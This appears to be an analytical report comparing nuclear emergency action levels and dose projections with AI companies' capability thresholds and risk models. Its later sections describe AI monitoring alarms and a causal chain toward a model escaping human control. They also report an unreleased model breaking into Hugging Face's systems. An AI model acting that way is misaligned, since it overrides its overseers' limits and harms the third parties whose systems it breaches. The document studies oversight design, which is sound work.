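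On the morning of 30 March, a supervisor moved gas between two tanks, knowing that some would leak out. At 08:01 a helicopter measured 1,200 mrem per hour, 130 feet above the plant's vent stack. Shortly before 09:00, officials at NRC headquarters heard, wrongly, that the plant's waste gas tanks had filled, which could have opened their relief valves. Lake Barrett, a section leader, had helped estimate the evening before how much gas would escape through those valves. When his superiors asked what dose rate this would cause offsite, he quickly calculated 1,200 mrem per hour at ground level and told them. Within about 15 seconds, someone in the room reported a reading of 1,200 mrem per hour from the plant.

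The officials treated the match as confirmation. They did not check whether the reading was taken on the ground or in the air, whether it was onsite or offsite, or which source it came from. They recommended evacuation, and the official who telephoned the state apparently chose the distance of 10 miles downwind himself. Thomas Gerusky, the head of the state's radiation bureau, knew about the reading and opposed the evacuation. Shortly after 10:00, the NRC's chairman told the governor that no evacuation was necessary. The governor advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and later advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave.

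Barrett had calculated the effect at ground level of a release that never happened, allowing for dilution on the way down, while the helicopter had measured a real release before the air had diluted it much. Today's action levels would exclude the helicopter reading, because a field survey counts only at or beyond the dose receptor point. They would not necessarily exclude Barrett's calculation, which was 20 per cent above the General Emergency threshold for an hour's exposure.

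### SPEEDI without a release

Japan had SPEEDI (the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information), a much better tool than a section leader's quick calculation. It divides the country into 250-metre squares and predicts how radioactive material will spread across them, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). When the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, SPEEDI ran, but nobody could supply figures for how much radioactive material was escaping. The government based the first evacuations on distance from the plant, not on SPEEDI's predictions.

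Users can run a dispersion model on an assumed release of one unit and scale the result once they know the actual release. Until then, the model's map can show that a village lies under the plume but not whether anyone there should leave.

Even the direction is useful only if officials know when the release will happen. A forecast in NRC (2011) for the plant on 15 March predicted wind from the north-northwest at 05:00, which would carry a plume down the coast or out to sea. By 18:00 the wind would blow from the east, carrying it inland. Officials using a map for the wrong hour could have sent people towards the plume.

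Official inquiries disagreed about how useful SPEEDI's predictions would have been for planning evacuations. The government investigation's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* listed the use of SPEEDI among the failures in the response outside the plant and concluded that officials should have used the system to plan evacuations. A separate commission, which reported to Japan's parliament, thought the predictions had limited value for such decisions. The Japan Times complained that an internal probe at the ministry that ran SPEEDI could not even establish whether its officials had discussed releasing the predictions.

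Both inquiries have a point, because they judged different uses of the maps. The maps could have helped people who were already leaving choose a route, if officials had issued a new one every few hours and explained what it left out. They could not show whether the dose in any town would exceed a protective action guide.

Later reconstructions suggest that the dispersion part of the system works fairly well. Researchers estimated the actual release by dividing measured air concentrations by those a unit release would have produced. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2012) found that release rates jumped on 12, 14 and 15 March. Using the estimated releases, a wider-area version of SPEEDI calculated caesium deposits over eastern Japan that agreed well with local observations.

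That agreement is weaker evidence that doses can be forecast during an accident, because the researchers inferred the release from measurements made during the accident and knew what the weather had been. An official on the morning of 15 March had few measurements and only a wind forecast.

### How the NRC reached 50 miles

In March 2011 the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the Fukushima reactors to evacuate, and said it would give the same advice in the United States under similar circumstances (NRC, 2011). Japan's evacuation zone then extended 12 miles. The NRC's spokesman told Time that the agency had to make assumptions about the releases because it lacked exact data.

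The letter to Senator Webb describes two computer calculations behind the advice. The agency called their assumptions "hypothetical, but not unreasonable". Both calculations gave the maximum dose at each distance, including four days of radiation from the ground.

| | Calculation of 15 March | Calculation of 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed damage | Unit 2's core melts out of its vessel and the containment fails completely | About a third of the cores of Units 2 and 3, and all the spent fuel in Unit 4's pool |
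| Assumed release | 170 million Ci over 10 hours | 210 million Ci over 15 hours |
| Weather | Lighter wind, stable air, light rain | Stronger wind, more mixing, dry |
| TEDE at half a mile | 5,400 rem | 5,400 rem |
| TEDE at 10 miles | 95 rem | 14 rem |
| TEDE at 20 miles | 63 rem | 13 rem |
| TEDE at 40 miles | 18 rem | 10 rem |
| TEDE at 50 miles | 8.1 rem | 9.9 rem |

The second calculation assumed a larger release, yet its dose at 10 miles was about one-seventh as high. The NRC attributed the lower doses to better dispersion and two extra days of radioactive decay before the release. The agency described its weather data as actual observations, but the data for the hours of the release were forecasts.

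Both calculations ended at 50 miles, where the projected dose was still eight to ten times the EPA's guide of 1 rem, so neither identifies 50 miles as the place where evacuation should stop. According to Scientific American, the NRC was already considering that distance on 12 March, three days before the first calculation. The letter says only that the calculations informed the decision "in part".

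Projected dose is proportional to the assumed release. With a tenth of that release, the 1 rem line falls between 40 and 50 miles in the first calculation and just inside 50 miles in the second. With a fifteenth, the line in the first calculation is still beyond 40 miles, but in the second, nobody from 10 miles outwards is above 1 rem, because the projected dose hardly changes between 10 and 50 miles. When dose varies so little with distance, a modest correction to the release can shrink the evacuation zone from 50 miles to less than 10.

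The totals at 50 miles are similar, but the main source of the dose also differs between the two calculations. In the first, 6.7 of the 8.1 rem comes from material that rain and fallout leave on the ground, so a family could avoid most of the dose by sheltering while the plume passed and leaving afterwards. In the second, 7.3 of the 9.9 rem comes from breathing the plume, so the family would have to leave or find good shelter before it arrived.

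Actual doses appear to have been far lower, at least in Minamisoma, 20 to 30 km from the plant. The NRC's two calculations projected 86 rem and 15 rem at 15 miles (24 km), while Murakami and colleagues estimate that the city's nursing home residents avoided only about 0.04 rem by leaving. The comparison is rough because the residents had already received some dose before they left, and because the NRC's figures apply to the most exposed spot in the plume's path, and the plume may not have crossed the homes. Even so, a gap of several hundred times is hard to explain unless the release was much smaller than projected or the plume went elsewhere.

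In the letter to Webb, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko defended the advice. He wrote that Japan had raised its estimate of the release and had taken protective action well beyond the first 12 miles. Those facts support acting beyond 12 miles, but they don't show that anyone 50 miles away faced 8 rem. Jaczko also wrote that the release had turned out to be long and slow, rather than large and quick as the NRC had modelled, and that Unit 4's pool looked less damaged than the agency had feared.

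In April, NRC officials told an advisory panel that the recommendation rested on incomplete information and assumptions, some of them from press reports, according to 6abc's *NRC* (2011). Michael Corradini, head of nuclear engineering at the University of Wisconsin, asked why the agency had not compared its model with radiation readings from Japan before publishing its advice. This is a stronger criticism than saying the NRC relied on assumptions, which it could hardly avoid with so little information from the plant. A few readings downwind could have shown whether the assumed release was far too high, as they did at Three Mile Island, though they could not have ruled out a larger release later.

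The advice was still defensible as a precaution for Americans, many of whom could leave without much official help. Ordering everyone within 50 miles to leave would have been much harder to justify, given how many frail people died after the smaller evacuation.

### Japan turns to measurements

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), set up after the accident, stopped treating SPEEDI as a primary basis for evacuation. Its revised guidelines reduced the forecasts to "reference information", according to *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*. An operating manual confirmed the change in October 2014, though the NRA was still expected to recommend the system for estimating exposure to radioactive iodine after an accident.

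People within 5 km of a plant are now supposed to leave based on the plant's condition, before a release. Those between 5 and 30 km first stay indoors, and officials use measured radiation levels to decide whether to evacuate them. According to *Major budget cut planned for radiation forecasting tool for nuclear accidents*, the reasoning is that measurements allow faster and better decisions than forecasts that may be wrong. The government planned to move money from SPEEDI to a system that shows central and local officials readings as they come in.

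Some local governments were slow to follow. The NRA had not explained how to use SPEEDI in evacuation plans, and several governments kept it in theirs because they assumed its predictions were still reliable. They had reason to want a forecast, since a county or prefecture needs to choose routes and shelters before radiation readings rise.

Relying on measurements avoids a repeat of the Goldsboro projection, but it can delay evacuation. In both of the NRC's Fukushima calculations, inhaling the plume accounts for about 70 per cent of the four-day dose at 10 miles (16 km), which is well inside the zone where Japan waits for readings. By the time readings on the ground justify an evacuation, residents may have received most of that dose, less whatever sheltering prevented. The policy works much better for a release that mainly contaminates the ground, because leaving a day later still avoids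 months of exposure.

In the United States, according to the National Academies, officials decide on evacuation, sheltering and potassium iodide in the early phase mainly from the plant's status and how they expect it to change. Japan does the same close to the reactor, and the two countries differ mostly in how they treat people farther away. For those people, a reasonable compromise would be to base preparations on plant conditions, use forecasts to choose evacuation routes, and adjust both as measurements come in.

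### Which errors change the class?

The effect of an error depends on how far the projected dose is from a threshold. The Alert and the Site Area Emergency each cover a tenfold range of dose. Suppose a true dose is equally likely to fall anywhere in one of those ranges, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the projection is too high by a factor of up to ten, then

chance of declaring the next class up = log₁₀(error factor)

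A projection that is twice too high raises the class 30 per cent of the time. A threefold error raises it 48 per cent of the time, a fivefold error 70 per cent, and a tenfold error always. Projections that are too low by the same factors lower the class equally often. Since weather or duration alone can produce errors of this size, a class based only on a projection between 10 and 1,000 mrem is quite likely to be wrong by one step.

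For a severe release, the emergency class is much less sensitive to errors in the projection. The NRC projected 5,400 rem at half a mile from Fukushima. If the release had been 5,000 times smaller than assumed, the dose there would still have been 1.08 rem, enough for a General Emergency under the American scheme. The 50-mile distance, however, would have been too large if the projection had overstated the release by much more than a factor of ten.

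Errors in wind direction usually don't change the emergency class, because the dose threshold applies at or beyond the receptor point on any side of the plant. But they matter a great deal to the people told to evacuate. If the wind turns from north to east, the plant may stay in a General Emergency while different towns need to evacuate.

At Three Mile Island, Crawford's projected dose was high enough for a General Emergency, but the readings in Goldsboro were too low even for an Alert by today's thresholds. Correcting the projection would not have lowered the emergency class, because the damaged fuel alone justified a General Emergency and the operator had declared one 20 minutes before the time on Crawford's sheet.

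Plant conditions give less protection against an underestimated dose when a release bypasses the containment unnoticed. An underestimate may delay an evacuation that people need, while an overestimate at least leaves officials time to check a reading before they order an evacuation.

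## What do current AI warning levels measure?

Most warning levels for AI measure what a model can do. A developer names a harm it wants to prevent, often measured in deaths and dollars, and acts when a model gains an ability that could lead to that harm. The main exception is thresholds for automating AI research, some of which measure how fast AI is improving. None of the capability levels works like a projected dose, which estimates the harm from one particular release of radioactive material.

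Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

OpenAI last revised its framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI posted no new version on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November. On 5 November it was still using the existing levels to rate a new model designed to find security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

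### A harm above, a capability below

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities that it can measure and that it thinks could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021.

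Three areas meet these tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly adds to an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

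In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. The table below sorts thresholds from both documents, along with one from Anthropic (2026) and an internal alarm that OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| What it measures | Source and level | Threshold |
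|---|---|---|
| Harm expected | OpenAI, severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Harm expected | OpenAI, systemic risk | more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
| An event that has happened | OpenAI, reportable incident | a safety incident that the law requires the company to report |
| A capability | OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
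| A capability | OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without people |
| A capability | OpenAI, High, cyber | automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| A capability | OpenAI, Critical, cyber | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
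| A capability | OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement (first test) | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| A condition in AI development | OpenAI, High, self-improvement | as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| A condition in AI development | OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement (second test) | a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
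| A condition in AI development | Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities |
| A condition in AI development | OpenAI, monitoring alert | a likely breach of a critical security boundary that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes |

OpenAI uses the two definitions of harm to decide which risks to track. A finding about the model's abilities, rather than either definition, then triggers the safeguards.

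The legal document comes closest to a tier based on expected harm. Before releasing a model, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the harm that would remain after safeguards, and it holds the model back if that risk is unacceptable. But it gives no figure for acceptable risk, and it judges the risk by reviewing the capability tiers. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when its rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

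### A smaller harm, the same capability

If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from its definition of harm, a smaller harm would have produced lower thresholds. The two documents allow a rough test of this because the legal document uses a much smaller harm. Its 50 deaths are at least 40 times fewer than "thousands", and its $1 billion is at least 200 times less than "hundreds of billions". Yet its upper two tiers for biological and chemical threats repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and its cyber tiers are very similar.

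In the nuclear scheme, by contrast, if the EPA cut its guide from 1 rem to 0.025 rem, engineers following the guidance would have to lower every monitor threshold by a factor of 40.

One could reasonably defend keeping the capability thresholds as they are. Abilities may arrive in steps, so that a model either can or cannot guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The resulting attack might kill 50 people or 5,000, and much the same safeguards would suit both. But if so, readers can learn little from the death and damage figures about where the thresholds are.

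Nuclear regulators' definitions have two parts, and meeting either is enough to start an emergency. At OpenAI, expected deaths lead to action only after staff have worked out which capability could cause them and tested for it. OpenAI has no backstop equivalent to the dose threshold. If a model scored below High on every test but helped with an attack in a way the tests had missed, OpenAI would have to find out from its monitoring or from an incident.

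A step up in AI warning level also changes the kind of danger, so it has no fixed size, unlike a tenfold rise in dose. For biological threats, OpenAI associates the High level with more frequent attacks using known agents, and the Critical level with new agents that could kill millions.

OpenAI treats High self-improvement as a sign that acceleration may be starting, and as a deadline by which its investments in safety research and security must be well advanced. In that respect the level resembles a Site Area Emergency. OpenAI does not specify any injury to people for this level.

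OpenAI measures some of these abilities against a fixed year, using 2021 for the tools available to a novice and 2024 for the productivity of its researchers. A fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model helps novices 20 per cent more than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the help is about two and a half times what it was.

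### When has a model reached a level?

An emergency action level at a power plant names an instrument and a reading, while OpenAI's definitions use words that are open to interpretation, such as "many", "hardened" and "meaningful". After the Hugging Face attack, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical cyber level. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asked OpenAI to explain "how this threshold works" if such an attack did not cross it. Another view was that the level might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

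The closest counterpart to an action level is a test score. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs quick evaluations, for which it has set in advance the scores that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule the threshold out, but a high one does not prove that the model has reached it. Staff then bring in expert testers and outside evaluations, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to get better performance from it.

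Uncertainty can therefore be enough to trigger action. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it added safeguards without waiting for proof. Plant operators apply a similar rule when they don't know a release's start time.

The rule works well as long as tests can rule out the level for most models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a developer can no longer rule out a level for any new model, every new model will trigger the warning, and the warning will no longer distinguish between them.

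### How much faster counts as a warning?

Two weeks later, Anthropic's completely rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Its section on AI research describes AI that would double the rate of progress and so could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

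The difference matters because researchers spend part of their time waiting for computers. As an illustration, suppose half of the time between one model and the next goes on training runs and experiments, and half on the researchers' own work. If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, the new cycle takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of the old time

and progress is only 1.33 times as fast. Even if the researchers' part took no time at all, progress would only double. To reach a fivefold acceleration, the part that AI cannot speed up would have to be no more than a fifth of the original cycle. AI might also find ways to run fewer or shorter experiments, which would raise these limits.

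A laboratory could thus automate its researchers' work completely and still not reach a fivefold threshold. OpenAI's Critical level covers this case, because meeting either of its two tests is enough. OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator, which should appear before progress accelerates, and the fivefold pace a lagging indicator, which can only confirm the acceleration. Similarly, the lower of Anthropic's two research levels from March 2025 was the automation of entry-level work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in the effective scaling of AI.

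As an example of the fivefold pace, OpenAI gives the improvement from its model o1 to its successor o3 in just four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. The pace has to last "sustainably for several months" to count. If staff take three months to be sure, the models gain

3 months × 5 = 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate

or about three generations, before the second test is met. Over the same three months, a twofold acceleration would add six months of progress at its own baseline rate. A twofold threshold therefore leaves less ground to make up once the evidence is in.

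A twofold speedup is also harder to tell apart from chance. Suppose new generations normally arrive 10 to 30 weeks apart. A generation that arrives after 10 weeks is twice as fast as the average, but that may just be normal variation. Three in a row at four weeks each would be hard to attribute to chance.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the pace with 2024 alone, while Anthropic compares it with 2018 to 2024, which includes years before the company existed. Anthropic's baseline must therefore be the progress of the whole field, which a developer can't measure from its own records. If AI was already improving faster in 2024 than in the preceding years, the gap between the two thresholds is even larger than the difference between two and five.

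Both companies count only acceleration that AI causes. If a developer buys twice as many chips and its models improve twice as fast, neither threshold should be met. To separate the causes, staff would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly. The High self-improvement level has the same problem on a smaller scale, since OpenAI must compare its researchers with what they could do in 2024.

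### Where the causal chain is cut

The thresholds for AI research are hard to classify because acceleration is the result of one thing and the cause of another. The chain that worries developers runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does most of the work of AI research.
2. AI capabilities improve faster.
3. New dangers appear faster than staff can test for them and build safeguards.
4. Someone misuses a model, or a model escapes human control.
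5. People are killed or injured.

The third step is the risk that OpenAI describes at the Critical level. The company fears that new capabilities and risks could emerge so quickly that its oversight practices would be "insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks", including the risk of losing control of the system.

Someone who studies research automation would end the chain after the first step and treat acceleration as a consequence, but for someone responsible for public safety it is a precursor, because three more steps come before any injury. Fuel damage at a nuclear plant is likewise both a consequence of lost cooling and a precursor to a release. The emergency scheme treats it as a precursor because the classes exist to protect people offsite.

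By that standard, a threshold on research acceleration is defined by a precursor. Engineers calculate a stack monitor's threshold back from a dose, but OpenAI does not present its fivefold figure as calculated back from deaths or damage.

Like harm, acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. A model's capabilities can be tested before it starts doing research, but a pace sustained for months can't be. An acceleration threshold may therefore come before the harm but still be late for the people who must keep up with the faster pace.

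Also, every plant operator tries to avoid fuel damage, while AI developers want faster research. OpenAI notes that self-improvement could bring helpful capabilities sooner. The staff who would have to declare that the threshold had been crossed may have spent years working towards it, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check the measurement.

A proposal from late 2026 would base warnings on a measure further removed from harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and want companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity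 of 10, and a better model would score lower.

Perplexity is a single number, so it looks more like a monitor reading than "meaningful" assistance does, but it has serious problems as a warning level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. That condition is closer to the third step of the chain and seems a better basis for a warning than perplexity alone.

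### An alarm with a time limit

The trigger that most resembles a nuclear action level is in OpenAI's research systems. Since the Hugging Face attack, automated detectors have monitored the internal activity of OpenAI's more capable models during training and evaluations that use tools. Other automated systems investigate suspicious cases and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

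OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the detectors flag something at 10:00, the alert should arrive by 10:30 and the decision by 11:00. After a 10:00 detection at a nuclear plant, the operator would have to declare an emergency by 10:15. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

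An hour is a long time for software that can send thousands of commands, but the rule sensibly stops the activity if staff are still unsure when the time runs out. A capability level has no such deadline, and a company can spend weeks deciding whether a model has reached it. The alarm also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

The alarm indicates that something meant to contain the danger may have failed, as the loss of a barrier does at a nuclear plant. It does not measure harm or capability. It applies to only one activity at a time and alerts only people inside the company.

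### Who has to be told, and when?

OpenAI's responses to its High and Critical levels include tighter security, safeguards against misuse and, at Critical, a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. They do not include notifying a government. Under the framework, OpenAI does plan to consult the US government about nuclear and radiological capabilities, but it is still researching that area and has not set levels for it.

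OpenAI's duty to report to authorities starts with an incident. Its staff investigate what happened, decide whether the law requires a report, and send the relevant information "within the required deadlines", including those for critical safety incidents under California's law. OpenAI sets no shorter deadline of its own and no time limit for deciding whether an incident is reportable. In contrast, a nuclear operator must notify state and local authorities within half an hour, even if nothing has leaked.

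Officials can also learn about a model's capabilities from the reports that OpenAI publishes at launch. OpenAI disclosed Astra's rating before launch because it thought transparency was important, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical cyber rating on the day of release. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether a published report needs updating.

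Reports at launch suit dangers that begin when outsiders get access, such as help for novices with biological weapons, but they are poorly suited to research automation, because a model can speed up a developer's research for months before anyone outside uses it. OpenAI's legal document applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the company's oversight. It places self-improvement under loss of control, and its tiers for that risk are based on how skilled, independent and evasive a model is, with no threshold for the pace of research. If a laboratory's research sped up fivefold, a report three months later would describe a model about three generations old.

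## Can an AI capability threshold be derived from a stated level of harm?

A capability threshold can be derived from a stated level of harm only very roughly, and so far only for some kinds of cyberattack. Researchers have built models that turn an AI system's test results into expected financial losses, and anyone can run such a model backwards to find the capability that corresponds to a given loss limit. But the loss estimates can span a factor of ten to a hundred, and the step from test score to real-world ability relies on expert opinion. For the automation of AI research, there is no agreed link between faster progress and harm, so a developer can't derive a threshold this way.

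### The two chains side by side

Engineers at a nuclear plant work back from a level of harm to a monitor reading in four steps. Doing the same for AI misuse also takes four steps, but much more of it is guesswork.

| Nuclear plant | AI misuse | Known for AI | Guessed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (cancer deaths) | Harm (deaths or financial loss) | rough costs of some past attacks | costs of attacks worse than any so far |
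| Dose at the boundary | Successful attacks | attacks that victims reported | how many attempts fail, and how many more AI will cause |
| Dispersion | Access and safeguards | who may use the model, and how its safeguards did in tests | how many attackers will get past them |
| Release rate | Capability | what the model has done in tests and incidents | what it would do for a real attacker |
| Monitor reading | Evaluation score | the score, which others can reproduce | how closely the test tasks resemble real attacks |

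The first nuclear link is uncertain too, since the EPA's range for cancer deaths spans a factor of ten. For AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examined two worms from 2017, which spread between computers on their own and destroyed or locked the data on them. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that either could plausibly have cost around $100 billion with modest changes. The harm from one kind of attack therefore varies by a factor of a hundred, even before accounting for any effect of AI.

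An AI developer sets a threshold before anyone has attacked, so it has to estimate how many people will try. The nuclear calculation doesn't need a similar estimate. An operator projects a dose from a release that is already happening or seems likely, so the frequency of reactor leaks doesn't matter. The data on attacks are poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes, while victims often stay silent to protect their reputations.

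Safeguards reduce the share of a model's capability that reaches attackers, much as wind dilutes a plume, but attackers look for ways around safeguards. Murray and colleagues left the effect of safeguards out of their calculations and assumed that attackers could use everything the AI can do, because prompts could still get around the restrictions on even leading models.

The last link, from score to capability, is the weakest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score with an increase in any part of the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that benchmarks mainly indicate whether a capability exists, and give little information about how likely or how damaging its use would be. Controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI would help, but they are expensive, and nobody can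 run one with a foreign intelligence service or on a model that doesn't exist yet.

Staff at a nuclear plant can correct their assumptions during an emergency by measuring the weather and sending out a survey team. AI developers can learn from incident reports, but only after attacks have begun, and the common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved.

### Setting the risk first

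Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that companies begin by deciding how much risk they will accept. They defined a risk threshold as a limit on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

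They would have a company derive its capability thresholds in three steps:

1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to harm.
3. Find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards.

Most industries compare each risk estimate directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues found a precedent for the indirect approach in US nuclear regulation, where the NRC uses safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

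One of their arguments is consistency. If a company sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately, it may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. A shared unit, such as expected deaths, would expose the difference. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Even so, they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any industry. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose assumptions that produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different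 steps of an attack to different assessors, so that none of them can control the overall estimate.

They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. If a project crosses a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than automatically stop the project.

The proposal also needs to start from a limit on risk, but the definitions of harm in OpenAI's documents and in California's SB 53 state a severity and no maximum probability. A developer can't derive a threshold from "$1 billion" without knowing whether a 1 per cent annual chance of that loss is acceptable. Halstead and Righetti see little consensus on the question and leave it to later work. The EPA had to settle a similar question by judgement when it chose 1 rem.

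### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks of one kind each year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $20 million:

1,000 × 0.01 × $20 million = $200 million a year

A regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most $100 million a year, which brings the permitted total to $300 million. If AI changes only the success rate, the highest rate within the limit is

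$300 million ÷ (1,000 × $20 million) = 0.015

The capability threshold is then whatever ability would raise the attackers' success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent. But suppose AI also raises the number of attempts to 10,000:

$300 million ÷ (10,000 × $20 million) = 0.0015

The success rate would now have to fall to 0.15 per cent, which would take much better defences. If it stayed at 1 per cent, losses would reach $2 billion. A test of how well the model carries out an attack could miss this danger, because the individual attacks have not improved.

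Other assumptions move the threshold as well.

| What else changes | Highest success rate within the limit |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5% |
| safeguards keep 80% of attackers from using the model | 3.5% for those who do use it |
| attempts rise in proportion to the success rate | 1.2% |
| the cost of each success rises to $30 million | 1.0% |
| attempts rise to 10,000 | 0.15% |

The developer still has to turn a success rate into a test score. Suppose experts believe that a model that solves half the tasks on some test would give attackers a success rate between 1.2 and 3 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, the added loss is between $40 million and $400 million, so the same score could put the loss well within the limit or at four times the limit.

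The limit also depends on the baseline against which added losses are measured. If each new model may add $100 million to the losses under the previous one, five models could raise the total from $200 million to $700 million without any of them exceeding the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider it unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems, or those of competitors. If companies could include the models they expect from rivals, each might behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

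### Nine models of cybercrime

The most detailed attempt to put real estimates into such a calculation comes from SaferAI, which researches AI risk management. In an early study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI asked experts what success on harder test tasks would imply for a real attack. It reasoned that many AI risks have no precedent, so the first estimates have to come from expert judgement, which the NRC also uses for power plants.

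Murray and colleagues extended the approach to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each necessary step, such as entering the network and moving around inside it. The researchers first used crime data and case studies to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

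The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each had to give as many as 50 best guesses, with a range and a reason for each. Doing this for every scenario would have been slow and expensive, so for the other eight the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

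Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so a threshold based only on attackers' skill would miss part of the risk in many of these scenarios, as in the worked example.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. Part of the reduction was probably an artefact, because the original estimates allowed for a small chance of very large losses, while the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower, which lowered the average.

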